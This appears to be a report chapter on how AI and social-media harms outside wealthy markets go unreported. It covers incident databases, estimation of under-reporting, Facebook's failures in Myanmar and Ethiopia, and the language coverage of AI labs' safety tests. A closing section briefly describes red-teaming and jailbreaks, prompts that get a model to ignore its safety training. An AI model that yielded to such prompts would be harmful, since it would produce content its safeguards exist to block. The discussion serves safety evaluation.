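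The OECD calls the entries in its incident monitor a useful starting point, but accepts that they are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards. It is developing a way for people to submit cases directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. An OECD paper based on the monitor is appropriately titled *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), because its numbers measure only what the media report.

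### What to compare the share with

Africa accounts for 1.3% of the OECD's entries and 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's. Whether those shares are low depends on the comparison. Africa has about 18% of the world's people, and its share of the OECD's entries is about a fourteenth of that figure, while its share of the AI Incident Database's is less than a quarter of it.

Population is a reasonable denominator for harms that can reach people who have never used AI, such as a scam with a cloned voice or a mistaken arrest after a facial recognition match. Bad advice from chatbots reaches only their users, so the number of AI users is a better denominator for it, and the amount of use is better still. No good figure exists for Africa's share of either, but it is surely below the continent's 18% share of world population. If Africa's share of use were 5%, the AI Incident Database's 4.2% would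 be nearly proportionate, while the OECD's 1.3% would still be about a quarter of the expected share.

A third option is to compare the share with news output, which tests how well a database covers the news but gives little evidence of how much harm occurs. Suppose African outlets publish 1% of the articles that Event Registry processes. An African share of 1.3% would suggest that the OECD's software treats African stories much like any others, and that the shortage arises earlier, because there are fewer journalists or because Event Registry follows fewer African outlets.

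Countries with equal amounts of news might still differ in what their journalists cover. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected about 31,000 English-language articles on AI from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Economic and environmental risks got the most coverage overall, but their share was much smaller in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got less coverage. Because the sample includes only English-language articles, it can't show whether journalists writing in Hindi, Zulu or Hebrew have different priorities.

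For harms to chatbot users, the number of users is the most sensible of these denominators. But the number of reports per user still depends on two unknowns multiplied together, the number of harms per user and the share of harms that get reported.

### How reports can misdirect effort

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
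| Harms per million users | 10 | 20 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 50 | 20 |
| Share of all harms | 20% | 80% |
| Share of all reports | 71% | 29% |

A lab that divided its effort in proportion to reports would spend 71% of it on Country A, which has 20% of the harm. Each harm in A would get ten times as much effort as each harm in B because A's reporting rate is ten times as high. This ratio would stay the same if B had twice as many users or half as many harms.

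Adjusting for the number of users would make the comparison more misleading. A has 0.5 reports per million users and B has 0.1, so B would look five times as safe as A, even though its users are twice as likely to come to harm.

If the lab knew the reporting rates, it could estimate the actual number of harms by dividing the number of reports by the rate: 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000 and 20 ÷ 0.005 = 4,000. But when the rate is low, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. If the lab believed that B's reporting rate was 1% instead of 0.5%, it would estimate 2,000 harms there, half the actual number.

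The example assumes the two countries have different faults, which need separate fixes. If the same fault causes the harm in both, a fix the lab makes because of A's 50 reports will help B just as much, and B's underreporting will do it little harm. The misallocation matters most for faults particular to B, such as errors in its main language.

### Estimating harms that nobody reports

Cities face a similar difficulty with fallen trees and potholes. They rely on residents to report them, so a neighbourhood with few complaints may have good roads or residents who don't call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use repeat reports of the same problem to tell these two cases apart without knowing how many problems there are.

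Suppose a branch falls across a pavement, and people who pass it report it independently of one another at an average rate of r reports per day. If it lies there for T days, the city should expect rT reports. The actual number varies by chance, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability that nobody reports the branch at all is:

probability of no report = exp(−rT)

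The reporting rate, meaning the share of branches that get reported, is therefore 1 − exp(−rT). But r is hard to estimate. The city can't average the number of reports per branch, because branches with no reports never enter its records and the average would be too high. It also doesn't know when each branch fell.

Liu and colleagues solve both problems by starting the clock at the first report. From then on the city knows that the branch exists, whether or not anyone else calls. They count the further reports until the city inspects the branch or a fixed period ends, and then add up the figures for all the branches:

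r ≈ repeat reports ÷ days of observation after the first report

For example, suppose a city watches 200 reported branches for ten days each (2,000 branch-days in total) and receives 100 repeat reports. The reporting rate r is then about 0.05 per day. The probability that a branch goes unreported for 30 days is exp(−1.5), or about 22%. If every branch lies there that long, 200 reported branches imply a total of about 257. In a neighbourhood where r is three times as high, about 1% of branches would go unreported.

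Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 220,000 requests about street trees in New York, and to other complaints in Chicago. They removed repeat calls from the same person where they could, because these don't indicate whether anyone else would call. They estimated that people in Manhattan took an average of 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in poor condition, while people in Queens took 4.3 days. For damage from roots, which is harder to notice, the delays were about 111 and 221 days. In New York, neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report faster.

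Raw counts would not have shown this, because neighbourhoods that reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded problems per tree. An analyst who took a low count as a sign of under-reporting would have picked the wrong neighbourhoods. The city's parks department is considering sending more inspectors to areas where reports come slowly. An AI lab could similarly test its models more in countries where few users complain.

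The method does not work for private chats. Dozens of people may walk past a branch, but only the mother in Kano saw the chatbot's answer, so once she has reported it, nobody else can. Such conversations produce no repeat reports however willing people are to complain, so the formula gives r = 0. That would mean nobody ever reports anything, which the mother's own complaint disproves. Liu and colleagues accept that their method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning, though their concern is that the people affected are likely to talk to one another, so their reports aren't independent.

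A lab might try to avoid this problem by treating the underlying fault as the event, instead of the conversation. If a model confuses syrup strengths for everyone, many parents will encounter the same fault, and every complaint after the first is a repeat. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar use of their method, on reports of software bugs. But the rate of complaints would then depend on both how often the fault does harm and how often people report it. Two complaints a week could mean that four children got the wrong dose and half the parents complained, or that 400 did and one parent in 200 complained. The lab would learn how quickly complaints about the fault arrive, but not how many people it hurts. It would also have to recognise that a complaint in Hausa and another in Spanish were about the same fault.

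Researchers also can't substitute news articles for repeat complaints. The AI Incident Database has between one and 58 reports per incident, but Richards and colleagues found that a single submitter often adds many of them. One submitter told them that they stopped when they found nothing new in the articles or ran out of time. Journalists also pick up stories from each other, so their articles are not independent. The method would probably work best on harms with many separate witnesses, such as a fake advert that thousands of people see, but the databases are already fairly good at finding those.

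### Which incidents draw a response

An incident can be recorded in a database without anyone responding to it. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, its editors have tagged reports in which a company that built or ran the system publicly acknowledges what happened. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a report with this tag.

Of the 163 tagged reports, only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the others were comments that companies had given to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, politicians and other people who weren't responsible for the system. In the official statements, companies promised to improve without explaining what they would do differently.

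Companies may have fixed more than 5% of the faults, because a lab can correct a model without announcing it and the editors may have missed some responses. The study is more useful for comparing incidents that drew a response with similar ones that didn't than for estimating how many faults were fixed.

Deepfakes drew the strongest reactions, even when nobody knew who had made them. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4% of all incidents in the database but 29% of incidents with tagged responses. In one case, students at a high school in New Jersey circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The police never recovered the images, but parents organised meetings, one victim lobbied in Washington with her mother, the state promised new laws, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. British newspapers also covered the story. Richards and colleagues suggest that people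 reacted strongly because the victims had no legal remedy. The families also had access to reporters and legislators, which fewer families in Kano would have.

Legal pressure seemed to matter when a large technology company harmed its own users. Richards and colleagues found seven such incidents that drew a response. In three, the authorities intervened, using trade or data protection law in at least two. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. Courts also had some effect on public bodies. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

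Organisations may also get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay offended users, but began a formal investigation within a month after another of its products harmed an organisation. This comparison rests on only two cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

They found no responses to incidents in which another business had built its product on a large technology company's language model. Many people in lightly regulated markets may use AI through a local bank, school or health app, so a harm there could reach the newspapers and the database without drawing a response from the company that made the model.

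## What social media companies noticed late, and why

Incident databases show which harms became public, but rarely what a company knew beforehand, who had told it, or why it waited. The evidence on these questions is unusually good for Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, because investigators reconstructed its response to ethnic violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia, and a former employee leaked a large collection of its internal documents. Facebook also had users worldwide long before ChatGPT existed, so its history is the longest record of how a technology company treats harms far from its headquarters.

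### Myanmar before 2018

In 2012 only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). New competition then cut the price of a SIM card from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had about 18 million active users there, many of whom used no other site. The company had no employees in the country and monitored Burmese posts from abroad, mainly through the contractor Accenture.

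Buddhist nationalists used Facebook to stir up hatred of Muslims in Myanmar, especially the Rohingya, a minority in the west of the country. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that UN investigators later found the army had done the same through a hidden network of Facebook pages. In 2017, about 700,000 Rohingya fled a military crackdown that the UN described as a campaign of killings, mass rape and arson.

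People who knew Myanmar had been warning Facebook since 2012. The table draws on Reuters and *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), a chronology by Myanmar activists who took part in many of the exchanges with Facebook.

| Period | Warnings | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | An activist spoke to executives at two conferences; a filmmaker met a vice president in California | Not known | Left the activist's emails unanswered; referred the filmmaker to other teams |
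| 2014 | Activists used calls and a private Facebook group; the government made contact after riots in Mandalay | One | Added a reporting form in Burmese; let the government report false news by email |
| 2015 | Two people with experience of Myanmar gave talks at headquarters | Two, then about four | Translated its rules; paid for awareness campaigns |
| 2016–17 | Local groups sent in posts by email, WhatsApp, Skype and Messenger | Not known | Dealt with the posts it received but usually left other copies up |
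| 2018 | UN investigators, US senators and the press criticised Facebook in public | About 60 by June, 99 by November | Expanded automated detection; banned army leaders and nationalist groups |

A reporting channel has to reach someone who can change the product, and many of these contacts did not. Aela Callan, the filmmaker, warned Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy in November 2013. He put her in touch with a project to bring the internet to developing countries and with two other officials. She told Reuters that none of them could deal with the actual problem.

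Ordinary users had even less chance of being heard. In August 2018, Facebook product manager Su (2018) admitted in *Update on Myanmar* that people reported bad content in Burmese at a low rate. Su blamed the reporting tools, users' unfamiliarity with the rules, and fonts. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used the Zawgyi font system, which is incompatible with the international standard, so their owners could not properly read Facebook's help pages. For years the reporting form had also been in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak.

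The activists recall Facebook staff telling them that users weren't reporting enough. That was true, but Facebook's own product caused much of the underreporting. More reports would also have achieved little, because hardly anyone could read them. A former reviewer in Manila told Reuters that he and his colleagues would say they didn't know the language and leave Facebook to sort it out.

Even experts struggled to get a post removed. A member of the activists' private group reported a photograph of an aid worker, posted with a caption calling him a traitor to the nation, and Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the member had reported the picture and not the caption. In another case, commenters on a post about a human rights defender were calling for people to kill him. The UN's fact-finding mission reported the post four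 times, and Facebook rejected every report. The post came down several weeks later, after the mission turned to a contact at the company, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months afterwards.

Personal contacts therefore worked better than other channels, and Facebook came to depend on them. One person told BSR, a consultancy that assessed Facebook's record in Myanmar, that the company seemed to have "outsourced the job to us". In September 2017 Victoire Rio, who worked at a technology hub in Yangon, emailed Facebook to warn that a campaign spreading on its Messenger app could set off violence across the country. She barely got a response. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, later credited the company's systems with catching the messages. Six Myanmar organisations wrote back that "your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised.

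Facebook's behaviour changed in 2018. In August it removed the army's commander-in-chief and others from its platform, as UN investigators published a report calling Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" (Jamieson and Whittaker (2018), in *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'*). Publicity was probably a large part of the reason, since activists had been giving similar warnings for five years. But the violence had also become far worse, and the record isn't enough to fully separate its effect from that of the publicity.

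The new investment did produce results. Facebook's software and staff had found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in late 2017 before any user reported it. That share rose to 52% by the second quarter of 2018 and 63% by the third, according to Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. The figure is easy to misread, because it is a share of removals:

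proactive share = posts removed without a user report ÷ all posts removed

Facebook's proactive share shows that it was relying less on users to report hate speech, which was sensible when so few of them could use the form. But the share could still be 63% if Facebook removed 100 hateful posts and missed 10,000, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech remained.

BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that civil society groups had been raising concerns since 2012. It recommended more staff with local knowledge, but cautioned against overestimating Facebook's part in the abuses, for which the army and government were responsible, and noted that nobody fully understood how posts related to violence offline. Facebook paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) dismissed it as "anodyne". There is little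 dispute about the delay itself, and Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough before 2018. It is much harder to say how many people would have been safer if the company had acted in 2014.

### Northern Ethiopia

When war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, Facebook already knew of the general danger, because it had conceded its failures in Myanmar two years earlier. According to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), digital rights organisations had written to Facebook that June, warning that posts could lead to violence against minorities. They asked the company to stop its algorithms from promoting incitement and to assess its effect on human rights in the country. A UN expert on free expression had called for more local support that April.

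During the war, Facebook also had a Trusted Partner programme, through which chosen organisations could alert it to harmful posts. A woman who worked for one of the Ethiopian partners told Amnesty that the company was extremely slow and didn't recognise what counted as hate speech locally.

About 25 moderators in Nairobi, working for a contractor called Sama, handled Facebook posts from Ethiopia, a country of 117 million people. They covered three of its 85 languages: Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. When they noticed a new term used to incite violence, they told quality analysts, who told specialists in Ireland. One moderator said that an answer could take months. In 2020 Facebook also had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia, and its automatic removal system could not read the local script.

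In an internal document from 2021, Facebook rated Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and scored its own capacity to respond at zero out of three. It planned to expand automated systems for languages including Amharic and Oromo in the first half of that year, but by then the war had been going on for months.

The best-known case is the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar. In October 2021 a Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers published his photograph, accused him of helping to massacre people and named the neighbourhood where he lived. His son Abrham repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's form. On 3 November attackers killed Meareg outside his home.

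Abrham got past every obstacle that would probably stop the mother in Kano. He recognised the danger before the attack, knew which company could act, found the form and submitted it. The reporting channel failed after his report arrived. He believes his father, a professor, would be alive if Facebook had taken the posts down, though neither he nor Amnesty can prove that, since the attackers might have found his father anyway.

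Abrham and two other petitioners are suing Meta in Kenya. Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the report's findings but could not comment further because of the litigation. It also said that it had invested more in automated detection in Ethiopia in 2021 and hired more Ethiopians, and that by September 2023 it could review posts in four of the country's languages. Its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had recommended an independent study of how people used Facebook to spread hate and rumours in Ethiopia. Meta replied in January 2022 that it would assess whether the study was feasible. By October 2023, Amnesty had found no sign of the study.

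### The country tiers

The inquiries into Myanmar and Ethiopia examined places where things had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how Facebook treated other countries. The leaked documents known as the Facebook Papers are better evidence of that. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, gave them to American regulators and Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies.

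At the end of 2019, Facebook's staff sorted countries by how much protection they would get around elections, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, "tier zero", for which staff would monitor the site continuously from "war rooms". Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in the next tier and would get somewhat less protection. Another 22 countries would get no war rooms. In the rest of the world, Facebook would review election material only if its moderators escalated it.

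That last rule made sense if moderators could see the trouble. But in 2020 Facebook had no misinformation classifier even for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, which it rated among the highest-risk countries. A country in the bottom tier therefore depended on people to report problems, and there might be few who could read its languages.

In 2020 Facebook spent 87% of its budget for developing misinformation-detection algorithms on the United States, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. But over 90% of its monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada. Facebook therefore spent at least 60 times as much per user on this work in the United States as it did elsewhere.

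The comparison overstates the difference in protection. The budget covered only the development of algorithms, and some of that work presumably helped users in other countries, particularly those who write in English. The United States also had a presidential election that year, and Facebook pointed out that most of its outside fact-checkers were based abroad. Still, a classifier trained on American English would have done little for someone writing in Amharic, and these factors would have to be very large to account for a gap of 60 to one.

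### Afghanistan and Arabic

A Facebook study from January 2021 looked at how people in Afghanistan, where the site had about five million users, could report hate speech. Only a few of the categories in the reporting form were in Pashto, one of the two main languages, and the Pashto for "hate speech" seemed to be wrong (Iyengar, in *Facebook has language blind spots around the world*). The instructions in Dari, the other main language, had similar faults. Facebook's rules were not available in either language, so an Afghan who managed to understand the form still couldn't check whether a post was forbidden.

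Correcting a form takes far less work than building a classifier, which took Facebook about a year. The Myanmar activists recalled that some of the improvements they asked for were as small as changing a word in the reporting form, and that even these did not get done. It seems likely that nobody with the power to change the form was responsible for whether Burmese or Pashto speakers could use it, since a shortage of money or training data can't explain why such small changes weren't made.

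Facebook made both kinds of mistake in Arabic, its third most common language. Its staff found that moderators wrongly treated inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time", according to AP. That figure is probably a share of the posts that moderators had acted on, since it can't be a share of all harmless Arabic posts. When users appealed against Arabic takedowns, Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half the cases.

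Hate speech got through at the same time because few reviewers understood the dialects of Yemen, Libya or the Gulf. Contractors ran the review offices, mainly in Casablanca and Essen, Germany, and hired locally because of visa rules. An internal survey suggested that the Casablanca staff could handle every dialect. One document disputed this, saying "this cannot be the case", though it acknowledged the pressure to claim it. A manager who trusted the survey would have missed the large gaps in Arabic coverage.

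The Arabic-language cases also show that a large number of reports may reflect organisation more than harm. Supporters of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad flagged dissidents' posts in bulk, and Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's former head of policy for the region, said Israeli agencies sent so many requests that they overpowered the system. Prioritising posts by the number of reports would have favoured the groups that could file them fastest.

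### When reports look worthless

In May 2019 Facebook decided to make hate speech harder to report. According to an internal note, reviewers found no violation in 75% of such reports and would do more good by looking for serious cases themselves. Facebook would add steps to the form and automatically close reports about posts that few people had seen or that seemed mild. The company was also overspending its budget for contract reviewers, according to the note.

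The reasoning has some merit, because many people report posts that they merely dislike, and reviewing those takes time that could go to reports of death threats. But the 75% figure is based on reviewers' decisions, and in some languages reviewers were often wrong. It would have counted all four of the UN mission's reports, and the first report about the aid worker, as unfounded. Until Facebook fixed a fault in 2020, its system also hid from reviewers the text that accompanied some reported photos and videos, so a reviewer could have seen a family photograph without the death threat written above it (TechCentral, carrying a Reuters report).

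Replacing reports with proactive searches also helps only where the company can search. Facebook had classifiers to find what users no longer reported in English, but it had none for Oromo, so extra steps in the form would have reduced its only source of information in that language. The change lowered the reporting rate worldwide, but it did the most damage where Facebook had no other way to find the harm.

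A recent test suggests that reports from Myanmar still have little effect. Between August 2025 and July 2026, an advocacy group judged 232 Facebook posts to be hate speech that international law allows or requires governments to restrict (Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026)). It watched each post for a month, then reported those still online from ordinary accounts inside the country and appealed when Facebook rejected its reports.

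| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before the group reported anything | 132 | 100 |
| After its reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

The first row is a real improvement on 2014, although some of those posts may have come down because other users reported them or their authors deleted them. The results in the second row look very poor, but those 100 posts had already stayed up through a month of Facebook's checks, so they were probably harder cases than average. Reports of fresh posts might do better. The timing of the rejections is more suspicious, because Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that the system may close reports automatically when they reach a deadline. It can't prove this, but Facebook did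 plan in 2019 to close some reports without resolving them.

These results matter more since January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would tolerate more speech in order to make fewer mistaken removals. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Almost all of the drop was in content Facebook found itself, whose share of removals fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. These shares imply that user reports prompted roughly 0.6 million removals in the first period and 0.65 to 0.85 million in the second.

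Some of the removals that no longer happened would have been errors, as Zuckerberg argued, and Facebook publishes no figures for Myanmar alone. But people in lightly regulated markets can't rely on fixes made for users elsewhere, because a company can withdraw protections worldwide as easily as it introduces them. Facebook's withdrawal followed a change of government in the United States.

### Sophie Zhang and the fear of bad press

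Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook until September 2020, worked on fake engagement, such as likes and comments from accounts that pretend to be people. She found politicians in many countries using it, and The Guardian published her account in 2021. In Honduras, staff of the president, Juan Orlando Hernández, were running hundreds of pages that posed as ordinary citizens and praised him. Zhang reported the network inside the company in 2018, and Facebook took almost a year to remove it. A similar operation by Azerbaijan's ruling party continued for more than a year after she reported it. By contrast, Facebook acted quickly on cases in South Korea, Taiwan and Poland.

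Zhang thought Facebook mostly acted on what might embarrass it. In a farewell memo that BuzzFeed News obtained, she wrote that short-term decisions were largely about public relations, and that someone had told her at a company meeting that anything in The New York Times or The Washington Post would get a higher priority. Neither newspaper writes about Honduras often. If she is right, a harm's location affected Facebook's response even after its staff had found the harm, because location changed the chance of an embarrassing article.

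Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities, and pointed to the many deceptive networks it had removed around the world. Her account is one employee's view, and much of this work was outside her assigned job, which may also have slowed the response. But the Honduran case still took most of a year even though it didn't depend on complaints, translation or reviewers who could read Spanish, so better detection alone would not have shortened the delay.

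Facebook's history in Myanmar fits her explanation fairly well. One person told BSR that Facebook took real action only after an open letter from local organisations got attention. Ethiopia fits less well, because Facebook gave the country priority in 2021, before Haugen's leak brought it much wider coverage.

### India, and the defence of ranking by severity

Facebook missed harmful material even in India, so neglect of small markets does not fully explain what it missed. India was its largest market, with more than 400 million users across the company's apps, and was in the top tier for elections. When staff studied how the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation, spread anti-Muslim material, they wrote that much of it went undetected because of "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers". A single user connected with the RSS had generated more than 30 million views.

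Facebook disputed this, saying that its software had screened Hindi posts for hate speech since 2018 and Bengali posts since 2020, and that it had added classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021. The study is undated, but a person familiar with the leak told Reuters that it was from 2021. Journalists couldn't tell from the documents whether the study was out of date, whether it referred to other kinds of classifier, or whether Facebook's classifiers were not catching the material.

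Because of India's size, social media companies set up war rooms and dashboards for its elections long before they covered its languages well. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities* compared Facebook's language gaps with the number of speakers and with the company's market share, and found that neither explained them. A language can therefore be low-resource inside a company even if, like Hindi or Bengali, it has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text.

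Politics was another obstacle in India, and a better classifier wouldn't have removed it. Because the RSS has ties to the government, the study's researchers had not yet nominated it for the company's list of dangerous organisations, citing "political sensitivities".

Facebook said in its defence that it did not rank countries by profit. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the system followed the UN's guiding principles for business, under which companies should consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. The company reviewed the ranking every six months. It also said it had spent $13 billion on safety since 2016 and had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages.

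Treating every country the same would be a bad policy. A false rumour is more dangerous during a civil war than in a peaceful country, and BSR itself had recommended putting more resources into high-risk places. The leaks are also one-sided. Many of the documents came from staff whose job was to find weaknesses and who had reason to stress them when asking for more resources, and few of these staff would have written memos about what was working.

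Even so, ranking countries by severity requires information about what is happening in each of them, and the principles can't supply it. In June 2020, staff who reviewed the data Facebook used to spot trouble found "significant gaps" in the countries most at risk, including Myanmar and Ethiopia. Where users couldn't read the reporting form and no classifier existed, a worsening situation would produce few signals. Facebook could make up for this with outside evidence, such as news of a coup or a war, but that evidence usually arrives late. Haugen said the company tended to add languages during crises.

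Ranking a country as a high priority also didn't mean that Facebook had reviewers or software for it. Ethiopia was a priority, but it scored zero out of three for capacity. By December 2020, Facebook had placed language experts in only six of the ten tier-one countries and in no tier-two countries.

Facebook preferred to judge itself by prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which it put at 0.05% in 2021. An internal note from March of that year estimated that it acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be true, because most posts on Facebook are harmless, so hate speech can be a small share of what people see even if the site misses nearly all of it. But a worldwide average is a poor measure of conditions in a country in crisis. If 1% of users lived somewhere with a prevalence of 2%, forty times the average, and viewed as much as everyone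 else, they would add only 0.02 percentage points to the worldwide figure.

### What disclosure has changed

When Reuters asked in 2018 how many Burmese speakers reviewed posts, a Facebook official said it was "impossible to know, to be definitive on that". The EU's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023, now requires them to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each.

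The first reports, in late 2023, showed large gaps inside Europe too. X, formerly Twitter, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German and 52 for French, but only two for Italian and one each for Dutch and Polish. Its next report, in spring 2024, showed that it had cut the team by almost a fifth and its coverage from eleven EU languages to seven. In May the European Commission formally demanded details of the cuts. X had to explain them but didn't have to hire anyone. Still, the published figures allowed the Commission to act without waiting for users to be harmed and complain.

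The moderator counts have limits. Some English moderators presumably handle posts from all over the world, a moderator may read several languages, and software does much of the work. The counts also don't measure how often moderators are right, which the accuracy figures are meant to do.

More importantly, the duty covers only the EU's official languages, so companies must report separately on Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but can leave out Hausa, Amharic and Burmese. James Okong'o, a journalist at the news agency AFP, has checked claims in Hausa, Swahili and other African languages. He wrote for Poynter (2025) that his team asked Meta for over three years for better tools to flag harmful posts in languages other than English, and saw no real progress. He also complained that Meta reports on what it removes but not on the complaints it ignores. Anyone who wanted to compare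 Meta's work in Hausa and German would have no figures for Hausa.

Appeals to the Oversight Board give a rough idea of who complains. The Board, which Meta set up and funds, hears appeals from users anywhere who disagree with a moderation decision. From October 2020 to June 2021, about 46% of appeals came from the United States and Canada, 22% from Europe, around 2% from Central and South Asia (which includes India), and around 2% from sub-Saharan Africa. Since fewer than 10% of Facebook's users lived in the United States and Canada, people there were more than seven times as likely to appeal as people elsewhere.

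The Board said it had reason to believe that users in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Facebook than users in regions that sent more appeals. It therefore did not take the low numbers from India and Africa as a sign that Facebook treated users there well. To appeal to the Board, a user has to know that it exists and must first have gone through Facebook's own appeals process, which is of little use to someone who can't read the form. The Board can choose cases from neglected regions to make up for this, as it did with Ethiopia, but it picks only a small number of cases each year.

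### Public posts and private chats

Outsiders could expose Facebook's failures because they could see the harm. Reuters and researchers at Berkeley collected more than a thousand hateful posts about Muslims in Myanmar, some of which had been up for six years, and activists could show executives a picture on a screen. Nobody can collect a thousand strangers' conversations with a chatbot in this way, and the mother in Kano may be the only person who ever sees the answer she got. The Messenger campaign of 2017 was also private, but people forwarded the messages until they reached someone who knew whom to email, whereas a person who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot has no reason to forward it.

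An outsider who suspects a fault in a chatbot can test for it, whereas activists in Myanmar had to wait for someone to post something hateful. A pharmacist in Kano, or a student in London who speaks Hausa, can ask a chatbot about children's medicines a hundred times and record the answers. The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask, and the victims would be the best source of ideas.

AI labs are also in a different position from Facebook. Facebook had to judge billions of posts by other people, some of whom worked for an army and were trying to evade its rules. An AI lab's own model writes the harmful answer, usually to someone who wanted a good one, so a single change to the model can prevent the same mistake in many later conversations. The lab also starts with software that can read Burmese and Amharic to some degree, whereas Facebook needed about a year to build each new classifier.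 How well current guard models work in such languages has to be tested experimentally.

In 2014, Facebook had every public post from Myanmar on its own servers but employed only one person who could read them. AI labs' access to transcripts is one argument for optimism about them, but Facebook's experience suggests that access is not enough without staff who can read the users' languages.

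## What AI companies learn from testers, user ratings and their own monitoring

In languages where Facebook had no classifier, it depended on user reports. Besides reading user reports, AI companies can pay testers to look for faults, learn from users' ratings of answers, and use software to scan the conversations on their servers. If these sources covered every country about equally well, it would matter much less that the mother in Kano never complained.

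### The languages that labs test

Red-teaming can lead to a fix quite quickly. When a tester gets a harmful answer from a model, engineers repeat the attempt, train the model or a filter to resist it, and keep the prompt as a test for later models. OpenAI describes a similar cycle for GPT-5.6, in which it reproduces reported jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), mitigates them and tests again. A fault therefore has a good chance of being fixed if somebody tests the model in the language where the fault appears.

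Labs publish some of their results in "system cards", documents that accompany a new model. The table compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's card dates from November 2025, and the model it covers is a generation older than Google's current models.

| Card | Languages in the main safety tests | Who did the testing | Results by language |
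|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Mostly Anthropic's own staff; outside firms tested hacking | One average for all seven |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Staff, outside testers and automated attackers | None; results are by type of harm |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Several, unnamed | Automated tests, plus specialists from outside the development team | One multilingual figure, given as a change from the previous model |

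Anthropic at least names its languages, so readers can see which ones are missing. The list includes Hindi, which gives the company some coverage of India, but omits Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Indonesian and Hausa.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests. That figure is an average over the seven languages, so it could hide a worse result in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts and six scored 99.9%, the seventh could score as low as 97.3%, and people writing in it would get harmful answers 27 times as often as everyone else. A gap that large is unlikely, because *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same seven languages. Fable 5.1's performance in languages Anthropic didn't test is much less certain.

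These tests would miss the wrong dose in any language, because they measure how a model handles harmful requests and the mother's request was innocent. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses, comes closer to catching such an error. It grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries between them. One of its themes is whether the model adapts its advice to local conditions, so OpenAI checked for this knowledge without waiting for anyone to complain. The score rose from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58.3 for Astra, but the Astra card gives only overall scores, so readers can't tell whether Nigerian parents now get better advice.

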